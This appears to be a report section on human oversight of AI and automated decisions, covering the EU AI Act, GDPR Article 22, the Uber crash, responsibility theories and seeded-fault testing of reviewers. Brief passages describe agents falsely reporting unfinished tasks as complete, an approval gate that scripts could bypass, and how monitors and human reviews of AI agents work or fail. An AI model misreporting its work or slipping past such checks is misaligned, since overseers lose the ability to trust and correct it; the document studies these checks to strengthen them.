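The European Commission's *Article 14* page includes a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a face out of a crowd. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Police, migration, border and asylum authorities are among the most likely users, but they are exempt if the check is disproportionate under EU or national law. Recital 73 of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows the two people to work for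 the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator.

A log can show that two people confirmed a match, but not easily that they did so separately. Suppose each checker, working alone, wrongly confirms 10 per cent of false matches (an invented figure). If their errors are independent, both will confirm 1 per cent. If the second checker can see the first one's answer and copies it half the time, both will confirm 5.5 per cent, but the log will contain two names in either case. A designer can prevent copying by hiding the first answer until the second checker has replied, though a close lookalike may still fool them both.

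### Later dates and late standards

Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), which postponed the start date to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The amendment did not change the wording of Article 14. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

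The amendment also relaxed a duty that affects how well overseers understand AI. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff were sufficiently AI-literate. They must now "take measures to support" AI literacy but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Deployers have a separate duty to choose competent overseers.

The postponement happened partly because technical standards were late. According to the text in the Official Journal of the European Union, their delay made compliance more burdensome than expected. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one standard, prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight. Such a standard could define "effectively" more precisely, and once the EU has formally recognised it, authorities would presume that a provider who follows it complies with the requirements it covers. National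 guidance, such as the *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, can help providers in the meantime, but it does not create the same presumption.

### When is a decision "solely" automated?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

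European data protection authorities said in 2018 guidance that a decision is still "solely" automated under Article 22 if the human involvement is only a token gesture. The person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision. If any human involvement were enough, a company could escape Article 22 by paying an employee to click "approve".

In a related case in December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and supplies the scores to banks. An applicant whom a bank had turned down asked SCHUFA for details of the score, but SCHUFA would not disclose how it had weighted the information. It argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, made the decision. The Court noted that a low score led to a refusal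 almost every time. It was also concerned that applicants would lack protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, because they would have to seek an explanation from the bank, which generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo and colleagues treat the bank as a human in the loop that reverted to trivial monitoring, the class in which a person can only accept or stop the machine's result. They also write that SCHUFA violated the GDPR. That goes further than the judgment, which interpreted Article 22 and left a German court to decide whether national law permitted the scoring.

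"Draws strongly" is closer to a measurable test than "meaningful" is. A bank can count how often it lends to people with low scores. But the Court set no threshold, and a low count could mean either that loan officers follow the score blindly or that they study each file and reach the same conclusion because the score is reliable.

Chiodo and colleagues suggest that SCHUFA could have avoided the problem by asking the bank questions during the calculation, such as whether an applicant's postcode is relevant. This might expose a dubious factor early. But the paper acknowledges that a bank clerk could give the same answer for every applicant, in which case a fixed rule could replace the clerk. The Court's test also depends on how heavily the bank relies on the score, and asking more questions doesn't necessarily change that.

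Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The Act does not define "meaningful", but it allows a minister to specify by regulation cases that do or do not qualify, so the test could eventually become a checklist. For now, the UK's data protection regulator expects the person to weigh up and interpret the system's output before applying it, according to guidance summarised by Chiodo and colleagues.

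For most kinds of personal data, UK law allows an organisation to make a significant decision without meaningful human involvement if it informs the person affected and lets them respond, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. The human role then begins after the decision, and only if someone asks for it.

### Nine jobs for the same person

Article 14 aims to prevent harm, while the right to contest a decision is partly about treating people with respect. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) identifies nine roles that a human may have. The last column of the table suggests what a specification of each role would need to include.

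| Role | Purpose | What to specify |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch errors, counter bias or adapt to unusual situations | Catch and false alarm rates for each kind of fault |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system in an emergency | Response time, regular practice and a safe fallback |
| Justificatory | Give reasons that make the decision legitimate | A record of the reasons the person actually relied on |
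| Dignitary | Protect the dignity of those affected | A hearing with someone who can change the outcome |
| Accountability | Provide someone to hold liable or to censure | A named person whose authority matches their liability |
| Stand-in | Represent human values, or show that something has been done | Whose values, and who chooses the representative |
| Friction | Slow the process down | A minimum delay |
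| "Warm body" | Preserve human jobs | The number of posts |
| Interface | Help people use the system | Whether users can get the help they need |

A reviewer can succeed in one role and fail in another. One loan officer may spot every faulty score but be unable to explain a refusal to the applicant, while another may listen patiently and explain clearly but miss most errors. The first would have a higher catch rate, but the second might better serve an applicant exercising the right to contest a decision. The friction role, which is to slow decisions down, may not need a person, since software can impose a ten-minute delay.

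Combining roles takes time. In the earlier queueing example, two reviewers could handle 20 escalations an hour at five minutes each. If writing down their reasons raised the time to 15 minutes each, the work would fully occupy five reviewers, so the company would need at least six to keep the queue stable. A law that adds a duty to give reasons may therefore make reviewers worse at catching errors if staffing stays the same.

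The 2019 fire at Notre-Dame Cathedral shows what can happen when a specification covers only one role. In France, fire alarms do not call the fire brigade automatically, because a person is supposed to filter out false alarms first. According to Chiodo and colleagues, the alarm sent the message "fire", without an exact location, to an employee on his third day in the job. He sent a guard to check an attic six minutes away, and the guard climbed to the wrong one. More than 30 minutes passed before anyone called the fire brigade. The arrangement made someone responsible for filtering out false alarms but set no time limit after which the fire brigade would be called anyway.

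Crootof and colleagues warn of what they call the "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into the trap when they respond to a weakness in an algorithm by adding a human, as if the combination would automatically have the strengths of both. Crootof and colleagues recommend regulating the whole system, including its technical design, the people and the organisation around them. They cite the rules for railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices as successes, and the 2021 draft of the AI Act as an example of what to avoid.

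### Do oversight requirements make things worse?

Ben Green surveyed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some restricted solely automated decisions, while others required human discretion or "meaningful" human input. Green concluded that people generally cannot do what these policies expect of them. The policies therefore create a false sense of security, make faulty algorithms seem legitimate and help agencies and vendors avoid accountability.

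Green proposed institutional oversight instead. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would have to review and approve the plan before the agency could go ahead.

Crootof and colleagues note that Green's 41 policies mix those that put a person in the loop of a decision with those that put a person on the loop as a supervisor. Their list of roles also suggests that evidence of people being bad at correcting algorithms does not show that they are bad at hearing complaints or explaining decisions. But this broader reply to Green defends only policies that clearly state those purposes. His criticism still applies if a government presents human review as protection against errors.

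Another response is to accept that overseers are unreliable and plan for it. Johann Laux (2024), in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes treating them the way democracies treat officeholders, with safeguards such as limited mandates, collective decisions and a duty to give reasons. His proposal is compatible with much of Green's, although Laux keeps the individual overseer.

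Evidence from outside government also suggests that Green's conclusion is too general. In the MASAI trial, radiologists working without AI caught about 74 per cent of cancers. A health service could present such a trial as the evidence that Green's first stage requires, but an agency could do the same only if it had measured its reviewers' performance.

### The Uber crash and the moral crumple zone

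If a reviewer is unable to prevent a harm, a court may still hold them responsible for it. In the 2018 Uber crash mentioned earlier, the self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while an Uber employee sat at the wheel to intervene if necessary. Chiodo and colleagues give the timings from the official investigation:

| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 minutes | The car enters self-driving mode, and the driver's only task is to watch |
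| 6 seconds | The driver looks down |
| 5.6 seconds | The software first detects the pedestrian, then classifies her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other" |
| 1.5 seconds | The software first predicts a collision and begins to respond |
| 0.2 seconds | The software starts to slow the car and gives the driver a first warning |
| 0.02 seconds | The driver takes the wheel |

Uber expected drivers to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot just above the brake. The company had also programmed the software to delay emergency braking for one second after detecting a danger, to avoid reacting to false alarms. The US National Transportation Safety Board named the driver's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor.

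In 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The driver faced a charge of negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Chiodo and colleagues write that civil liability also fell on the driver, but this leaves out the settlement Uber reached with members of the victim's family within two weeks of the crash.

Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision and protects the people inside, the nearest human absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it.

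The driver and Uber both contributed to the crash, but only the driver was prosecuted. Although the warning came too late to be useful, the driver's job was to watch the road without waiting for one, and the police called the crash "entirely avoidable". Uber had designed a job that consisted of watching a car drive itself, and lapses of attention in such a job are predictable.

A person can also be blamed before anyone has examined the system. In April 2025, two men got into the Melbourne Cricket Ground with guns, and early reports suggested "human error" by security staff. The AI scanner had flagged both men, but staff did not check them with a metal detector. Chiodo and colleagues point out that the scanner may have raised so many false alarms that the staff were tired or had stopped trusting it. If so, the operator could have prevented the error by adjusting the scanner or adding staff,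 and retraining the guards would not have been enough.

The AI Act could create similar situations. Providers write instructions for overseers, and IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* reports that if the system causes harm, it will matter how closely the overseer followed them. Suppose the instructions require careful review of every output, and the employer assigns a reviewer 400 outputs a day. A reviewer who spends a minute on each has evidently not followed the instructions, but only the employer could have allowed more time.

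### Does involving people more make responsibility less clear?

Chiodo and colleagues argue that designers face an "unavoidable" trade-off between explaining a decision and establishing who is responsible for it. If a system consults a person several times, each question reveals something about the calculation, which makes the process easier to explain. But each answer affects the later questions, and each question may affect how the person sees the case, so it is hard to tell which answer or machine step led to a bad result. If the person only approves the final output, their contribution is obvious, but the calculation remains hidden.

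The paper offers a prose argument for this but no proof. It defines a real query mathematically but gives no measure of explainability or responsibility, so a theorem could not show that the two conflict. Two of the paper's cases also fit the argument poorly. The Uber driver could only let the car continue or take over, and the bank received a single score and then decided. By the argument, responsibility should have been clear in both cases, yet people disputed who was responsible in the Uber case and who had made the decision in the bank case.

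Better records might also weaken the trade-off. Suppose an agent asks an engineer ten questions before it reconfigures a server, and the change causes an outage. If the software saved its state at each question, an investigator can go back to the fourth, change the answer and let the agent continue. If there is now no outage, the fourth answer made a difference. If changing any of three answers would have prevented the outage, responsibility is shared rather than unclear.

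Chiodo and colleagues anticipate part of this reply and doubt that logs are enough. After the changed answer, the agent may ask something it never asked the engineer. The investigator then has to guess what the engineer would have replied, or ask an engineer who now knows about the outage. An agent based on a language model may also behave differently on each run, so the investigator would need many repetitions and would end up with a probability. Replay therefore solves only part of the problem, and it works best when the questions are few and mostly independent.

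Courts can also assign liability without establishing who caused the harm. The paper's example is mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos exposure can cause. When someone had worked for several employers, doctors could not tell whose asbestos had caused the disease. In 2006, the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that each employer who had materially increased the risk could be liable for a share of the damages. For example, an employer responsible for 30 per cent of the exposure time would pay 30 per cent. Parliament changed the rule the same year so that a victim could recover full damages from one employer, who could then seek contributions from the others.

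Chiodo and colleagues suggest a similar approach when a person and a machine have jointly caused harm. A court could then hold a company liable for poor training, excessive workloads or biased data even if nobody could prove which of them caused the harm. Dividing the damages would be harder, because asbestos exposure can be measured in time, but there is no obvious way to compare a biased dataset with a tired reviewer. Parliament's version leaves that problem to the companies rather than the victim.

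### Answering for the instructions

Baum and colleagues base responsibility on what a person does before the agent acts. They argue that reviewing every step of an agent that handles dozens of items an hour would remove the benefit of having it, and that reviewing overall patterns afterwards may be too late. The principal, the person the agent acts for, should therefore write a "normative agenda" that states the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, the values it should weigh, and when it must escalate. The principal then reads the records of the agent's actions and revises the agenda.

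Their example is an agent that manages a research-group leader's correspondence. Over a week, it declines a series of meetings, each for a sensible reason such as a full calendar. But most refusals go to students who need supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. No single refusal would have looked wrong to a reviewer. The leader sees the pattern only after reading the week's record and realising that the agenda never mentioned a commitment to students.

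If harm occurs, the principal has to answer for it even without being at fault, which Baum and colleagues call "strict moral answerability". To answer means to give reasons, and it does not in itself imply blame. The principal owes an answer because they had an earlier opportunity to take precautions against that type of harm, even if they could not have foreseen the particular case. Who else must answer depends on what went wrong:

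| What went wrong | Example | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the agenda or the review | A confidential draft leaks in a way nobody could have foreseen | The principal, without blame |
| The principal's work | The leader never reads the records | The principal, who is open to blame unless there is an excuse |
| The technology | The agenda forbids sharing drafts, but the agent shares one | The provider |

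More than one party may have to answer for the same harm. In the third case, the leader may also owe the injured colleague an explanation. Baum and colleagues hold that more responsibility for one party need not mean less for the others.

This account makes the supposed trade-off less important. The colleague knows from the leader's role whom to ask for an explanation, so nobody first has to work out which step caused the leak. However, explaining a failure without being blamed for it is harder in a workplace than in theory. An employer looking for a culprit may well blame whoever signed the agenda, even if the employer's own rules determined much of its content, and the principal could then become a new moral crumple zone.

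The agenda could also become a formality. Baum and colleagues recognise the danger of "oversight theatre", in which an organisation keeps immaculate agendas and inspection records that change nothing. They add that current agents may not follow an agenda reliably enough, citing tests in which agents reported unfinished tasks as complete. They conclude that organisations should postpone using a high-risk agent until they can oversee it effectively.

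They consider the approach compatible with Article 14, but it is uncertain how the AI Act would divide the duties. The deployer would probably be responsible for writing the agenda. However, if a court decided that the agenda substantially modified the system, the deployer could legally become a provider and take on the provider's heavier obligations.

The account also covers only a single human principal. It leaves out shared oversight and institutional principals, so it does not directly apply to Uber, or to SCHUFA and the bank. It does not determine who should compensate the victim either. The research-group leader may owe a colleague a full explanation for the leaked draft, but whether the leader, the university or the provider should pay for the damage is a separate legal question.

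## How can one test whether the human is doing the job the design assumes?

Anyone who builds a pipeline around a reviewer assumes a level of performance, for example that the reviewer will catch 90 per cent of the harmful actions the gate escalates. An organisation can test this assumption much as it tests the gate. But a reviewer could score low because they did not understand the action, were tired, had no way to stop it, or did not care.

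Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, turn these into four conditions, which could also specify what "effectively" means in the AI Act. An effective overseer has causal power, meaning they can change what the system does or its effects. They have epistemic access, meaning they know enough to see the risk and what to do about it. They have self-control, so they can choose an action and carry it out. And they have fitting intentions, meaning they want to reduce the risk.

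Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and don't say how much is enough, so their conditions suggest what to test but not what score to require. They also offer no empirical validation of the conditions, as Jarmak (2026) points out in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*.

### What a tester can observe

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an article on AI in software security, lists indicators of whether human review works. Most of them fit one of the four conditions:

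| Condition | What to observe |
|---|---|
| Causal power | Time taken to halt the system in drills |
| Epistemic access | Catch rate without the machine's help; information missing from decision records; judgements recorded before the machine's verdict appears |
| Self-control | Review time compared with the time available; length of the queue; catch rate over time |
| Fitting intentions | Override rate compared with the machine's error rate; conflicts of interest |

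Causal power is the easiest to test. Jarmak recommends disabling the gate's components one by one in an isolated environment, refusing actions each time, and checking whether any refused action still runs. Jarmak's own approval queue failed such an audit because, when components were missing, scripts could bypass the step that should have waited for a person.

How quickly people intervene also matters. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) describes an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours before anyone stopped it. A test that measured only how quickly people respond to flags would have scored this team highly.

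Epistemic access is harder to observe if the reviewer has already seen the machine's answer. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a judge who sees a high risk score for a defendant and then pays more attention to evidence that supports it. Ghanem therefore wants reviewers to record a judgement before they see the machine's recommendation. Suppose a reviewer is right at first in 40 of 50 cases where the gate is wrong, but in only 25 after seeing its verdict (invented figures). In 15 cases the reviewer was right and then deferred to the gate, so more training in the subject would not help much. In a hybrid pipeline, the first judgement is never fully independent of the gate, because the reviewer knows that the gate escalated the case.

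The average review time can be a misleading measure of self-control. Even when the median is five minutes in a ten-minute window, a reviewer who approves a 200-line change in four seconds can't have read it. The job may also be at fault if it is too dull to hold a normal person's attention, as the Uber test driver's was.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a study of how to design the overseer's job, accepts that designers may be unable to stop people with ill intentions or conflicting interests from overseeing badly. Testers can't observe intentions directly, but behaviour can reveal them. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist overseer of university admissions who overrides high rankings for applicants of colour. A tester could look for this by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent ethnicity.

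Ghanem argues that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not really reviewing. How strongly an absence of overrides supports this conclusion depends on the number of cases. If the gate is wrong 2 per cent of the time, even a perfect reviewer has a 36 per cent chance of finding nothing to override in 50 cases, but only about a 1 in 24,000 chance in 500. An override rate that matches the gate's error rate does not show that the human is reviewing either, since a reviewer could override 2 per cent of cases at random.

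### Running a seeded-fault test

A seeded fault is a known bad case that a tester places in the reviewer's queue. Pistillo and colleagues cite two precedents from the United States. Airport security staff see fictitious weapons projected onto live X-ray images, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the tester knows but they do not. For a gate that escalates an agent's commands, a test could go as follows:

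1. Choose a type of fault, such as deleting files outside the user's project, and the catch rate the design assumes.
2. Write faulty and harmless cases, and have independent experts confirm which are which.
3. Insert the cases at random times among real escalations, and make sure that approving one has no effect.
4. Record each decision and how long it took.
5. Calculate the catch rate and the false alarm rate, with their margins of error.
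6. Show reviewers what they missed, then replace the cases they have seen.

Suppose reviewers catch 54 of 60 seeded faults. Their observed catch rate is 90 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 80 to 95 per cent, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 20 per cent. How much this uncertainty matters depends on the gate. In this report's first example, the gate allowed 10 per cent of harmful actions and escalated 20 per cent, so the pipeline would miss between 11 and 14 per cent.

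A perfect score also leaves the true miss rate uncertain. If that rate is m, the probability of no misses in 60 independent cases is (1 − m)^60. This falls to 5 per cent when m is 4.9 per cent, so a reviewer who misses nothing in 60 cases may still miss nearly one fault in 20. The upper limit is approximately 3/n, where n is the number of seeded faults. Showing that the miss rate is below 1 per cent requires 299 seeded faults in a row without a miss. At 20 a month, this would take about 15 months, during which the reviewer may have changed.

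Small tests are also poor at detecting decline. If the score drops from 54 to 48 out of 60, the estimated fall is 10 percentage points, but the 95 per cent interval runs from a rise of 3 points to a fall of 23.

A team's average catch rate can hide differences between reviewers. If six reviewers each receive ten faults, and one misses six while the others miss none, the team's catch rate is 90 per cent even though that one reviewer caught only 40 per cent.

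The faulty cases give the catch rate and the harmless ones the false alarm rate. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, combine the two rates in a standard measure of sensitivity:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A reviewer with a 90 per cent catch rate has a d′ of 2.93 if they wrongly block 5 per cent of harmless cases, but 1.81 if they wrongly block 30 per cent. A reviewer who decides at random has a d′ of 0.

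The tester must also decide where to plant the faults. Planting them in the reviewer's queue measures how well the reviewer catches them. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting them throughout the agents' activity, which measures what gets past the monitors and the people together. The two results can differ widely, because reviewers can't catch a fault that automated filtering has already removed. According to figures that Pistillo and colleagues cite, automated monitors at Anthropic flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 after further automated filtering.

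Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of this kind for the people who review AI companies' internal agents. In a study of 1,053 testers, Anthropic similarly planted dangerous commands, but in a coding tool's permission prompts.

### Where seeded faults mislead

Reviewers may behave differently when they suspect a test, and Pistillo and colleagues think such tests plausibly overstate real performance. Ghanem recommends keeping the test cases secret and changing them regularly, partly because an attacker who learned the cases could work around them.

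Seeding also makes faults more common. If one escalation in 1,000 is really harmful and the tester adds ten seeded faults, the reviewer sees about eleven times as many faults as before. People may look harder when they expect to find something. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) found this effect in AI reviewers that checked drafts for wrong figures. The researchers told each reviewer how common errors were and what a check and a missed error would cost. Almost every reviewer checked either nothing or everything, and switched near the 4.5 per cent error rate at which checking became worthwhile. Human reviewers would probably change more gradually.

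This extra alertness can be useful, and Ghanem recommends seeded faults partly to keep reviewers vigilant. But an organisation that stops seeding faults can't assume that the measured catch rate still holds.

The most serious limitation is that nobody can seed a fault they haven't thought of. Even among known types, some are easier to plant than others. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best reviewer caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, made by deleting information instead of inserting a mistake. A test that used only inserted errors would have missed this weakness. It would also be of little use for the police summary discussed earlier, where the danger was a missing alibi.

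One check on the seeded cases is to compare them with the agent's own faults. Ghanem defines a ratio:

ρ = miss rate on the agent's own faults / miss rate on independently seeded faults

If reviewers miss 10 per cent of seeded faults but 30 per cent of the agent's own, ρ is 3, and the seeded test makes them look much better than they are. To calculate ρ, someone has to find the agent's faults another way, such as by a slow, thorough audit of a random sample. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that companies also record defects found after human review, and how long each took to surface. These records can include faults that nobody foresaw, but not those that are never discovered.

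### How much of the outcome comes from the person?

A catch rate measures how well someone decides. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, by Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, measures how much difference the person makes. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

Here Z is the final outcome and p(z) is the probability of each possible value. If an action is equally likely to run or be blocked, H(Z) is 1 bit. If the outcome is certain, H(Z) is 0. The human share of responsibility is then

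Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z),

where Y stands for everything the machine observes, concludes and recommends. H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once Y is known. If the machine's output completely determines the outcome, the person's share is 0. If it reveals nothing about the outcome, the share is 1.

Suppose a gate recommends blocking 500 actions and allowing 500, and a reviewer makes every final decision. The table assumes that any disagreements are split evenly between the two groups.

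| Reviewer's behaviour | Disagreements in 1,000 cases | Human share |
|---|---|---|
| Always agrees | 0 | 0% |
| Almost always agrees | 2 | 2% |
| Agrees 99% of the time | 10 | 8% |
| Agrees 90% of the time | 100 | 47% |
| Tosses a coin | About 500 | About 100% |
| Always does the opposite | 1,000 | 0% |

The reviewer who disagrees twice scores only 2 per cent, but may be doing an excellent job. If the gate made exactly two mistakes and the reviewer corrected both, nobody could have done better. A reviewer who reversed two correct recommendations would get the same score. The coin-tosser gets the highest score despite being useless, and the person who always does the opposite of what the gate recommends scores zero, because the recommendation still predicts every outcome.

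A low share may even be the best possible result. In Douer and Meyer's example of a weapon that classifies targets, a perfectly rational operator relies more on the machine as it improves. Once the machine's d′ is more than double the operator's, the human share falls below 20 per cent. The score can still reveal the mismatch between duty and influence described earlier.

The formula assumes that the person and the machine behave consistently over time, which fatigue and learning both violate. A follow-up, *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023), suggests applying it to periods when behaviour was stable. The formula can't be applied to a single accident, because one event isn't enough to estimate a probability distribution.

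For single events, they propose asking how reasonable the person's choice was, given what they knew. Their example is the bank UBS, which lost over $2 billion to unauthorised trading in 2011 after failing to act on a warning from its own systems. The chief executive resigned. But if such systems raise many false alarms, ignoring one warning may have been sensible at the time. The measure is

reasonableness = e^(U(chosen) − U(best)),

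where U is the expected value of an action on the information available. The best action scores 1. An action worth one unit less scores 0.37, and one worth ten units less scores 0.00005. Someone has to decide what counts as a unit, and that choice can make the same decision look defensible or absurd.

### When a better machine leaves a weaker reviewer

A reviewer who passes every test with the machine's help may fail without it. Gan and Gan model an organisation that uses an automated checker and must decide how much to spend on keeping its staff able to find errors by themselves. Staff lose skill unless they practise, and practice slows the work.

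The model treats human skill and the checker as separate sources of evidence, whose contributions to d′ squared add up:

d′² = 0.25 + K + C

K is the skill that staff have gained through training and practice, C is the checker's contribution, and 0.25 is what people could manage without special training. For a team with a K of 0.48 and a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, one more unit of skill raises the catch rate by about 10 percentage points when the checker is weak (C = 2.25), but by only 0.2 points when it is strong (C = 16). If the checker fails and C drops to zero, the same increase in skill raises the catch rate by about 16 points.

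While a strong checker works, the organisation therefore has little reason to pay for skill. The table shows what happens in Gan and Gan's simulation when the checker fails after working for a long time:

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Catch rate with checker | Catch rate when it first fails | Catch rate ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
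| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The model assumes that nobody is careless and that the organisation foresees the loss of skill and bears the full cost of every missed error. Over a long period that includes checker failures, the organisation misses 8.8 per cent of errors with the strong checker and 15.0 per cent with the weak one, so the strong checker is still better on average. But an attacker who could wait for the checker to fail would face a team that misses 78.5 per cent of errors.

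An organisation that wants a minimum catch rate during failures must hold skill in reserve, because training started after the failure comes too late for the first decisions. If a share q of skill survives each period and new training takes L periods to have an effect, the required reserve is

K at the start ≥ K* / q^(L − 1),

where K* is the skill needed for the minimum catch rate. With q at 90 per cent and L at four periods, the organisation needs 1.372 times K*. For example, catching half of all errors at a 5 per cent false alarm rate requires a K* of 2.46, so the team should start with 3.37. If it started with only 2.46, its catch rate would fall to about 41 per cent before the new training took effect.

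The figures are illustrative, and the mechanism remains unproven. The closest evidence comes from an observational study of colonoscopy. After clinics introduced AI assistance, doctors working without it found precancerous growths in 22.4 per cent of procedures, down from 28.4 per cent before. Gan and Gan note that the study can't separate lost skill from changes in effort or in the patients. The prediction could also fail where a tool makes expertise more valuable, or where training replaces the lost practice.

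Some regulators already require practice. In the United States, a nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter and pass an annual operating test to keep an active licence. Gan and Gan suggest similar rules for people who check automated work, but with the minimum based on a required catch rate instead of hours.

Seeded faults can test the reviewer's skill, provided the reviewer works without the checker, but the test would need many cases. With 100 faulty and 100 harmless cases, the standard error of the intermediate team's d′ squared is about 0.8, more than twice the 0.37 that Gan and Gan give as one period's loss of skill. A single retest of this size would probably not reveal the decline until it had continued for several periods.

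The reserve can be smaller if the organisation has another way to handle a failure. When the strong checker fails, accepting a false alarm rate of 20 per cent instead of 5 raises the team's catch rate from 21.5 to 50.6 per cent without any extra skill. A pipeline that blocks every action while its gate is down needs no reserve during that time, but the agent can't work until the gate is restored.
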